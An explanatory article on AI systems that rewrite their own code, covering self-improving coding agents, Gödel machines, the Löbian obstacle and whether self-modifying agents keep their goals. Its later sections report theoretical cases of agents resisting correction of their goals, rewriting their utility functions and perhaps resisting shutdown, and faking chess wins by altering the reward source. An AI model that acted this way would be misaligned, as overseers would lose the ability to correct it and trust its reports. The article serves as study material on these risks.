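# General-purpose AI that rewrites its own code: how it would work, what could go wrong, and when it might arrive

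## What a self-rewriting general problem solver would be

A self-rewriting general problem solver is an AI system that can do many kinds of tasks and change its own program to do them better. Suppose someone asks such a system to find a bug in a large piece of software, but the work goes slowly because the system's own program handles files inefficiently. The system rewrites that part of its program, runs the new version on some test problems, and compares its scores with the old version's. Whichever version scores higher continues the job and does any later rewriting.

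Limited self-rewriting systems exist, mostly for programming tasks. The full version, which would design and train better AI systems without people, does not exist, and researchers disagree about whether and when it will. They disagree partly because people use "self-improving AI" to mean very different things.

### The parts of the system

Most current attempts are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside it, of which a large model has many billions. During training, a procedure that people wrote runs through enormous amounts of text and practice tasks and adjusts the weights a little at a time, until the output comes closer to what the developers want. This takes a great deal of compute (processing power), and running and testing the finished model adds to that. After training, the weights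 usually stay fixed.

A language model alone only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the ordinary program around it. The scaffold holds the model's standing instructions (its prompts), supplies tools such as a command for opening a file, and passes the result of each step back to the model. A model working in such a loop is an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, likewise counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it answers once. The scaffold is readable text, so a programmer or an agent with file tools can open it and change a line, whereas nobody improves a model by reading its weights and correcting them one by one.

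The last part is the evaluator, whose score determines whether a changed version is kept. It can be a mathematical proof, a suite of software tests, a person, or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because "better" must be defined before a change can count as an improvement.

### An agent that gives itself a better editing tool

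Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison built a self-rewriting agent, which edits the program it runs on and then runs on the edited version (*A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, 2025). At the start, it could open files, run commands and overwrite files. It had no tool for changing a single line, so making a small correction to a long file meant rewriting the whole file.

The researchers' program scored the current version of the agent on several benchmarks and stored it, with its scores, in an archive. It then instructed the best version so far to look through the archive, find an improvement and write it into the agent's code. The program scored the new version and repeated the process. Success on the problems made up half of the score, and cost and speed a quarter each, so an edit that made the agent cheaper or faster could raise the score even if it solved no extra problems.

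The agent soon wrote itself what it called "smart" editing tools, which change a chosen range of lines or apply a list of differences. One benchmark tested editing directly by giving the agent a file from a real project and having it turn the file into the project's next saved version. The score started at 0.82, reached 0.92 after two rounds, fell back to 0.82 in the third, peaked at 0.96 in the sixth and ended at 0.91. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, the share solved rose from 17% to 53%. The 53% is the best of fifteen rounds on a small sample, so luck probably inflated it, though the final round also reached 51%. The agent used the same commercial language models throughout, without any retraining, so all the changes were in the scaffold.

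A better editing tool helps a coding agent with both its ordinary tasks and rewriting itself, because it uses the same tool on its own code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about code-inspection tools, which can help the agent with an ordinary repair and the next time it examines its own code. This overlap is the main reason self-rewriting began with programming. An agent that became better at translating poetry, for example, would be no better at editing its own program.

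### What a system can rewrite

The scaffold is the easiest part to rewrite. An edit takes effect as soon as the new version starts, and the agent in the example above needed about an hour to make one.

A system could also rewrite the code and data that train its model. It might alter the training program, or write practice problems with worked answers, and then start a training run that produces new weights. The first distinction in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) is between updates to the model, like these, and updates to the scaffold. The effect of a change to the training code or data can be measured only after the model has been trained, which is expensive. That expense is one reason *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which presents another agent that rewrites its scaffold, left training scripts for later work.

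The most ambitious target is the design of a successor model, perhaps with a different internal structure and training method. The old system need not change at all, so "self" is an odd word for this process. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, raised the same problem with repeated rewriting, since little of the original code would remain after enough rounds. He proposed thinking of the system as creating a different system that is better at the same goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a broader form of improvement, in which AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers can produce the improvement together without any single program having to rewrite itself.

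### What the full scenario requires

The first requirement is generality, which is hard to achieve. By the fourth round of the experiment by Robeyns and colleagues, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 17% to 38%, but its score on contest-style programming problems had dropped from 65% to 54%. With only 50 problems in each set, some of this is noise. Still, it illustrates Yampolskiy's point that when a change to any general-purpose system helps in one area and hurts in another, it is unclear whether the new version is an improvement. The agent also gained little on mathematics and science questions. The reasoning model it called for help scored 87% and 79% on the two question sets by itself, while the full starting agent averaged 76%.

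Generality also makes evaluation harder. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys 45 self-improving systems, 69% of which work towards a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Much of what people would want from a general problem solver, such as planning a research programme or giving sound advice, has no such target.

The system must also be able to read and change the program it runs on. To change anything deeper than the scaffold, it needs the training code, the data and the compute for a training run. An ordinary chatbot may write excellent code but have no way to read or change its own.

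Finally, no person chooses or approves the changes. Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of human involvement: a person reviews every change; an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the results and decide what goes into use; or the system generates, checks and applies its changes with no human review. In nearly all the work they survey, people audit the results. Even when no one approves individual edits, people have usually made many decisions beforehand. Robeyns and colleagues chose the benchmarks, wrote the loop and fixed the scoring formula, and the agent had no part in those decisions. In the systems that *MetaRSI / RSI2* covers, the routine that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program.

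The phrase "without people" therefore needs to be defined each time it is used. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* allows a system's improvement to be called autonomous even if the system depends on human power stations and data centres, but requires a statement of how much people still do, and where. That seems the right standard, because a laboratory in which AI writes all the code but people choose every experiment is much less autonomous than one in which people only pay for the electricity.

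### Two things it resembles

Ordinary machine learning also changes a system by repeatedly adjusting its weights, but the training procedure stays as people wrote it. A chess program can become very strong by playing against itself without getting better at learning. Yampolskiy reserves "recursive" for a system that "gets better at getting better". Adding hardware doesn't meet his definition either. A system that buys more memory runs better, but it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory to qualify.

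Self-modifying code, in the old programming sense, is a program that overwrites its own instructions while it runs. Early programmers used it to save scarce memory. Virus writers use it to evade antivirus software, and the Linux operating system patches parts of itself at start-up to suit the computer's processor. In these cases a programmer worked out the changes in advance, and nothing checks whether the altered program is better than the original.

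### Good's argument and the seed AI

The idea that such improvement could run away goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. His argument in the essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (cited as 1965 or 1966) goes as follows.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
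2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached the condition to the last step that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay by Vernor Vinge, quotes this condition. Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century.

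The third step is fairly secure given the definition. If people managed to design the machine, and the machine designs better than people do, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. The fourth step needs the extra premise that each gain in intelligence improves design ability enough to keep the process going, which the definition does not guarantee. According to Yampolskiy, the philosopher David Chalmers made this premise explicit as the "proportionality thesis", which states that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Good also doesn't say how long each generation would take.

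Good started from a machine already far more intelligent than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the name "seed AI" to a different starting point, an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it (Yudkowsky 1999, in a mailing-list message headed "Re: seed AI"). According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, the program may begin with very little intelligence and reach human level or beyond through many rounds of rewriting, without human intervention. The general name for this process is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same.

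### Three events that people call "arrival"

Some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others use it only for AI that does the work fully autonomously, according to the Associated Press article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The computer scientist John Thickstun told the agency that a version of it has been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the autonomous kind as AI that designs the next version of itself, then the version after that. They can both be right because they are describing different things, so a predicted arrival date means little unless the forecaster specifies which one it refers to.

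Self-rewriting agents have scored better than the versions they started from, as the agent with the editing tools did. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later, higher score of 78.3% on a 60-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified. That result used a newer language model, so the increase from 53% does not measure progress in self-rewriting alone.

Another is autonomous successor-building, in which an AI system designs and trains the next model with no human involvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Outsiders know only what AI companies publish, so undisclosed systems could exist.

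People worry most about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's own contribution keeps making progress faster without faster growth in people or compute. Wen (2026), in a survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies do not show that improvement reliably accelerates.

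Each of these events can happen without the next. An agent can rewrite its scaffold for fifteen rounds and triple its score without ever starting a training run. Even if AI systems build their successors unaided, each could add less than the one before until progress stops. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. In his illustrative figures, the first pass makes it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.

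AI development might also accelerate before AI is fully autonomous, with people still choosing the experiments and AI doing a growing share of the other work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate of this effect by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR found that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised its benchmark scores in one year by as much as had previously taken two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR attached substantial uncertainty to the estimate, and Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, it shows only a single doubling of the pace. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if AI's contribution made progress faster again in each following year, without faster growth in staff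 or computing power to explain it.

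## Systems that rewrite themselves only on proof

Robeyns and colleagues chose between versions of their coding agent by test scores, which luck can inflate. A stricter self-rewriting agent would change its code only after proving mathematically that the change will help. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described such an agent in *Gödel Machines*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs. Nobody has built a complete one, but the design shows what it would take to guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement.

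### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine starts with a human-written program, which Schmidhuber calls p. Two parts of p run side by side. The problem solver deals with the outside world, and it can be any existing method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for changes to p that it can prove useful. If the task were to find a bug in a large piece of software, the solver would look for the bug while the searcher looked for a better way to find it.

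The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it takes as true without proof. People write the axioms into p at the start, and they describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the initial program itself, bit by bit (this isn't circular, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program)
- the environment, meaning how the machine's inputs may depend on its earlier outputs
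- the rewards and costs of events and actions
- the utility function, which is the overall measure of success
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability.

The environment axioms can be quite vague. They might state only that the environment follows one of a large set of probability distributions, without specifying which. The usual utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

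u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here t is the current time step, r(t) is the reward at that step, T is the last step of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given the present state of the machine and its environment. The formula accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, because the machine could have earned rewards during those steps.

The searcher looks for proofs by running a great many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each one tries to build a proof line by line. It can add a line only by copying in an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording something it has just read from the machine's memory, so no invalid step can get in. It also writes switchprog, a candidate program to replace some or all of p.

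### The target theorem

The machine runs switchprog only if a proof ends in a statement of the following form, the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here u is the utility function, and t₁ is slightly in the future, so the machine has time to check the proof before it acts. s(t₁) is everything in the machine's memory at t₁, and Env(t₁) is the state of the environment at that time. The switchbit is a single bit of memory: if it is 1, switchprog takes over, and if it is 0, p keeps running. The symbol ⊕ sets this bit to the value shown and leaves everything else unchanged. The theorem compares two futures that start out identical except for this bit, and it is true if switching at t₁ has the higher expected utility.

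The right-hand side includes the value of rewrites that might be found later. If p keeps running, the searcher does too, and it might find a better rewrite an hour from now. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that making this rewrite now has a higher expected value than searching further.

This is the basis of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem. The theorem assumes that the utility function can be formalized and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction. Under those assumptions, any rewrite that the machine makes after proving a target theorem is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber adds that no separate level of the system has to supervise later rewrites, because the utility of a rewrite already includes its effect on all the rewrites that follow.

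The machine is optimal only relative to the axioms, hardware and proof searcher that people supplied, and it is not guaranteed to find a rewrite. Assuming that the axioms are consistent also provides little assurance in practice. Consistent axioms can still describe the world incorrectly, in which case a rewrite that they prove to be good may do harm.

### One rewrite it can prove useful and one it cannot

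Schmidhuber sketches a case in which the proof is short, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose the machine runs for a million steps and earns 1 point for every step in which it presses a lever. Its initial solver, a very general method, spends the first 600,000 steps preparing and earns nothing during that time. At step 1,000, the searcher evaluates a rewrite that drops the preparation and just presses the lever. Any rewrite takes at least ten steps under the hardware axioms, and this one takes exactly ten.

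If the machine switches, it earns a point in each of the remaining 998,990 steps. If it doesn't switch now, it can start pressing one step later at the earliest, so it earns at most 998,989 points. The first number is larger, which proves the target theorem. The machine doesn't need to work out what further searching would have found. It can also delete its proof searcher when it switches, since pressing the lever requires no proofs.

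One example of a useful but unprovable rewrite involves a machine that runs forever and can pull one of two levers, once. Its initial program will pull the left lever, which earns 1 point. The rewrite would make it pull the right lever, which earns 2 points but also starts a second computer. This computer works through every possible proof from the machine's own axioms, forever, and deducts 10 points if it ever derives a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

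If the axioms are consistent, the deduction never happens and the rewrite gains a point. But to prove that, the machine would have to prove its own axioms consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. The machine will therefore pull the left lever and miss the extra point. People could add an axiom stating that the old ones are consistent, but the enlarged system couldn't prove its own consistency either.

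Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either. This seems too hasty in the lever case, since a person confident in the axioms would pull the right lever. His better reply is that results of this kind depend on processes that never end, while a real machine will meet only a limited number of events. If the second computer stopped after a fixed number of steps, the machine could in principle check all of them, though whether it could in practice depends on how much computation that would take.

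### Why nobody has built one

The initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of its running time, and the share shrinks quickly as the technique gets longer. In a language with ten instructions, a technique 20 instructions long might have a share of 1 in 10²⁰. A computer that runs a billion steps per second would then run for more than 3,000 years before executing that technique's first step. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher is slower than the best technique by at most a constant factor, but in this example that factor is 10²⁰.

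The machine can improve its searcher, and he regards this as its main advantage over earlier universal methods, whose search routines are fixed. But the slow searcher has to find the first improvement. He ends his paper by asking which useful theorems people should supply at the start, so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch. He also expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. For example, if the fridge is empty and the shops close in half an hour, a machine that needs food can prove that it should leave now without first proving which route is best.

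The environment axioms are hard to write for a different reason. An axiom about a chip's instruction counter is easy to state because the chip has a specification, but no comparable specification exists for a software company's customers or the behaviour of a disease. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can handle uncertainty by including probability theory, and that scientists routinely write down their assumptions about the world. But scientists can drop an assumption they find to be wrong, whereas the Gödel machine can learn from its inputs only in ways that its axioms allow. A false axiom may permit a harmful rewrite before any evidence against the axiom arrives.

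Work did begin on a real implementation of the Gödel machine. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) discussed how to build one. By the time the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interviewed him for *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system in which a running program can read and change its own code, its variables and the record of what it is currently doing. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program could interrupt itself to do this about 50 million times a second. The program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the underlying system.

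Steunebrink considered the problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time solved, but the proofs remained to be done. He was working on a description of Sleight's rules of operation that a program inside it could reason about. He did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would handle running code that was short of resources and included the prover itself. Later systems named after the Gödel machine, such as Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, replace the proof with tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, does the same.

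### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that also relies on proofs, even with unlimited computing power and perfect axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyzes it for an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. The agent departs from the default only if it can prove that another action is at least as good.

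Suppose this agent considers replacing itself with a successor of the same design. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what situations will come up, and a cleverer successor may choose actions that the agent would never have thought of. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat the general problem of reasoning reliably about a successor far more intelligent than oneself. The natural argument covers all the actions at once:

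1. The successor departs from the default only if it has proved that the other action is at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does is at least as good as the default.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is a problem if the successor uses the same proof system as the agent, called T. The agent would then have to prove, within T, that everything T proves is true. In particular, it would have to prove that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 is not 1, it would follow that T never proves 0 = 1. T would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

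Löb's theorem makes the restriction more exact. Let φ be any statement, and let Prov(φ) stand for "T can prove φ". Then:

If T proves "Prov(φ) → φ", T also proves φ.

In other words, unless T can already prove a statement, it can't prove that its own proofs of that statement are reliable. Adding the second step to T as an axiom would let T prove anything, including that every available action is at least as good as the default. Without that axiom, the agent can't complete the argument and rejects even an obviously safe successor.

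Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger of too much trust with an agent whose only goal is that someone or something presses a button at some point. At each step, the agent can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, so waiting is fine. Each later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. The obstacle blocks this bad argument as well as good ones, so an agent that uses ordinary set theory and has no axiom of self-trust can't justify waiting and presses the button.

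The simplest workaround is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system, so that each can prove less than the one before. T₀ is ordinary set theory, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, and the sequence has no weaker system for another successor.

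Fallenstein found a more promising approach, an infinite sequence of systems in which each trusts the next. This trust covers only certain statements, roughly those claiming that some condition holds at every time step, where a computer can check any single step. "For every n, the AI has not destroyed the world by step n" can be a statement of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares show how to express a comparison of expected rewards in this form, provided that later rewards count for less and a program can calculate all the quantities involved. A third approach, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, uses probabilities instead of proofs, but it runs into almost the same procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares considered finding a fully satisfying solution to be still an open problem.

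They also argue that the obstacle applies to Gödel machines. A machine needs the second step above to rewrite itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms, but it can't take that step. The right-hand side of the target theorem raises a further difficulty. Carrying on leaves a Gödel machine in control, and the machine can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, it could accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best possible one. It can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a given rewrite is better than carrying on.

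This suggests that proofs justifying a rewrite will be scarce where they matter most. It does not refute Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which only concerns rewrites for which the machine has found a proof. The lever-pressing rewrite can still be justified, because no program could earn more than a point per step and the new code contains no prover that needs trusting. Another of Schmidhuber's examples looks less secure. He suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding rewrites sooner is only useful if the rewrites are good, and the machine can't assume that a rewrite is good whenever its axioms prove it is.

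It is less clear how much this matters for AI that doesn't use formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but reply that it is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and that the button argument needs only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, however the agent arrives at that trust. Any agent that approves successors by reasoning about them therefore seems to need some account of why that reasoning deserves trust. An agent that instead tests its successor on a set of problems avoids the logical obstacle but gives up the guarantee that a proof would provide.

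### Whether the system would keep its goal

So far the utility function has stayed fixed, but it is part of the code, and the machine could rewrite it too. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a clever machine would keep its goal rather than give itself an easier one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) present his argument as follows in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. An agent chooses actions that help to achieve its present goal. Changing the goal is itself an action, and it would make the future agent work towards something else. This usually makes the present goal less likely to be achieved, so the agent has a reason not to change it.

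By design, the Gödel machine can change its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to the current one. Schmidhuber uses this to answer the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus function that promises huge rewards. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves the same point for agents that don't search for proofs, provided they modify themselves only for a strict gain.

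Everitt and colleagues show that the argument depends on how the agent values the future. In their example, an intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1, the maximum, no matter what happens on the board. They consider three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time.
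- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts the future as if its own behaviour would stay the same after the change.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and predicts correctly how its changed self would behave.

To see why they act differently, suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 per move while it plays to win and 0.1 once it stops caring about the result. Each move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a reward of 1 on every move forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Playing to win is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and playing carelessly is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.

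| Agent | Value it assigns to keeping its goal | Value it assigns to the change | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Is indifferent, so may do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function because the new one will assign the maximum value to everything. Everitt and colleagues consider this the most dangerous kind, since such an agent might then aim only to survive and keep receiving its high score, and could be hard to switch off. The ignorant agent has no incentive either to change its goal or to avoid changing it, and may damage itself by accident.

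For realistic agents, they prove that if the initial agent acts optimally, every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function. This strengthens the 2011 result because it holds even when the agent may make changes that bring no gain. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and its designers don't need to penalise self-modification.

Everitt and colleagues call part of this nearly tautological, and it is. An agent that perfectly predicts the effects of its actions and judges them by its current goal will not make what it considers a mistake about its goal. Their analysis is useful because it makes both conditions explicit, which Omohundro's argument does not. They warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for its actions, may be built in the hedonistic way.

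The theorem also doesn't rule out several other failures. It covers changes to the utility function but not to the reward that the function takes as input, so a realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. If designers let the agent's utility function change as it gradually learns its goal, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because those actions lower its expected utility in the short run, even though they might reveal that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

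### Agents that make mistakes

Real systems are not perfectly rational, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the reassuring result then fails. They examine four kinds of imperfection:

- The agent sometimes chooses an action that isn't the best one.
- Its goal differs slightly from what people value.
- Its model of the environment is inaccurate.
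- It gives future rewards the wrong weight compared with present ones.

The ability to self-modify can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that started with the right goal can gradually lose it.

Small errors could compound over many rewrites. As a rough calculation, if every rewrite preserved 99% of the agent's performance, 37% would be left after 100 rewrites and less than 1% after 500. An agent that can't modify itself may make the same small mistake every day, but its mistakes don't change the code that makes its later decisions.

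The result shows only that this can happen. Tětek and colleagues find that the size of the effect depends on the kind and size of the imperfection, so an agent with small enough errors, or one that rarely rewrites itself, might lose little. Their model is also mathematical, and experiments are needed to test whether working agents drift in this way.

One response is to have people catch the errors before they build up. Steunebrink suggested something similar in his interview with MIRI, several years before this result. He doubted that anyone could start an ideal algorithm and then just wait, and thought developers might have to raise a self-improving system much as parents raise a child, testing and correcting it regularly. But this only works if the system accepts the corrections. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers got the initial utility function wrong and later try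 to fix it, a realistic agent will resist, because it judges the correction by its current utility function.

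## Agents that rewrite their own code and keep what tests better

A coding agent would probably write better code if it could test that code, but nobody can prove that it would. A testing tool that works well in one setup may hinder the agent in another, and the result depends on how the agent's language model was trained. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, use this example to explain why they dropped the Gödel machine's requirement for proof. They give the agent the tool, run it on a set of problems, and see whether it solves more of them.

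Testing rewrites instead of proving that they help made working systems possible. Nobody has to write axioms about the world, and a language model can suggest sensible changes without searching through all possible programs. But the agent no longer has a guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement, because a test covers only the problems in it. Some rewrites also raise the score without making the agent better at its task.

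### A program that improves programs, including itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied the idea to a short program that they call an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function for scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, scores each one and returns the best:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

Here I is the improver, u the scoring function, s the original code, L the language model and s′ the improved code. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can take itself as s. It then needs a way to score improvers, which is to try each one on n practice tasks and average the results:

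û(I) = (1/n) × Σ u(I(u, s, L))

In round t, the current improver rewrites its own code, using û as the scoring function:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

The practice task was to work out a hidden rule for labelling strings of ten bits. The rule picks some of the ten positions and labels each string by whether those positions hold an odd or even number of ones. A program is given labelled strings, a few of them mislabelled, and has to label new ones. With GPT-4 as the language model, average accuracy on new instances rose over the first three rounds. Some of the improvers GPT-4 wrote kept a list of the best attempts and developed each one further. Others tried bold changes early and cautious ones later.

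Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers on five other tasks without changing it further. It beat the original on all five, raising the score from 21% to 75% on a standard logic puzzle but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, the same procedure lowered average performance over the rounds. Only 12% of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One of its improvers replaced text at random in a few lines of code. This usually did little harm to a short solution but damaged the much longer improver, which then had to do the next round of rewriting.

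GPT-3.5 had started with the higher score, 65% against GPT-4's 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mostly to GPT-4 attempting more complex solutions that ran out of time. So a model's initial score on a task is a poor guide to whether it can improve the program around it.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer keeps only one improver at a time, so it can't go back after a bad round, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every working version. Its first version is a simple coding agent with two tools, a command line and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. An ordinary program, which the agent can't change, runs the rounds.

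The program begins by choosing a parent from the archive. It gives each agent a weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

α is the share of problems the agent solved, and n is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few chances. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all the agents. For an invented archive of three agents, the formula gives:

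| Agent | Problems solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

Here, the best agent already has four children, so it isn't the most likely to be chosen as the next parent. Even the worst agent is chosen about one time in nine.

Next, a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It reads the parent's code and the record of a problem the parent failed to solve, including the parent's log, its attempted fix, and the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. o1 is instructed to list possible improvements to the agent and choose one that would help with any software project. It then writes up its choice as a feature request.

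Showing o1 the hidden tests could let answers leak into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and the changes and found no sign of this.

The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and the changed copy becomes its child. The program tests the child in stages, because testing one agent on 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified costs about $350. Every child gets ten problems, and those that show they can still edit code get another 50. A child that solves more than 40% of these 60 and ranks among the archive's top two gets 140 more.

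Finally, the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The program discards the rest. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code.

### What 80 rounds produced

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50.0% of the problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. That was comparable to the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but below the best commercial agents.

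The agent gained an editor that could show chosen lines and replace a particular piece of text. It also began to make several attempts at each problem and have a language model choose between them. These changes resemble those that Robeyns and colleagues' agent made to itself. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

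Another 80 rounds used Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the exercises. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 exercises that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

The difference between 38% on the 50 exercises and 30.7% on the full benchmark is about what one would expect from choosing the best of many agents on a small set. Part of the winner's score is luck, and part may come from changes that especially suit those exercises. Still, the score on the full benchmark more than doubled, and the process seems repeatable, since three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

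### How much of the gain came from self-rewriting

In the full system, improved agents do the rewriting, and an archive provides agents to branch from. To see the effect of each idea separately, Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, search exercises |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any rewriting | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
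| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system made almost no progress without an archive, because one poor rewrite spoiled later rounds. It did much better when it always chose the highest-scoring agent, as Robeyns and colleagues did, but it still got stuck sooner than the full system.

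The version in which the first agent writes every change is the most informative about self-rewriting. This agent never gets better at rewriting, yet it produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench Verified and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. More than half of the improvement could therefore be achieved without recursion, by having a fixed agent try many changes and keeping those that tested better.

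Recursion seems to account for some of the rest. In the full system, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, against 32.5% when the first agent wrote every change, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at rewriting. Both versions ran for the same number of rounds, but the full run on SWE-bench cost more than twice as much, about $22,000 against $10,000. More money might not have helped the simpler version much, since its gains tapered off early.

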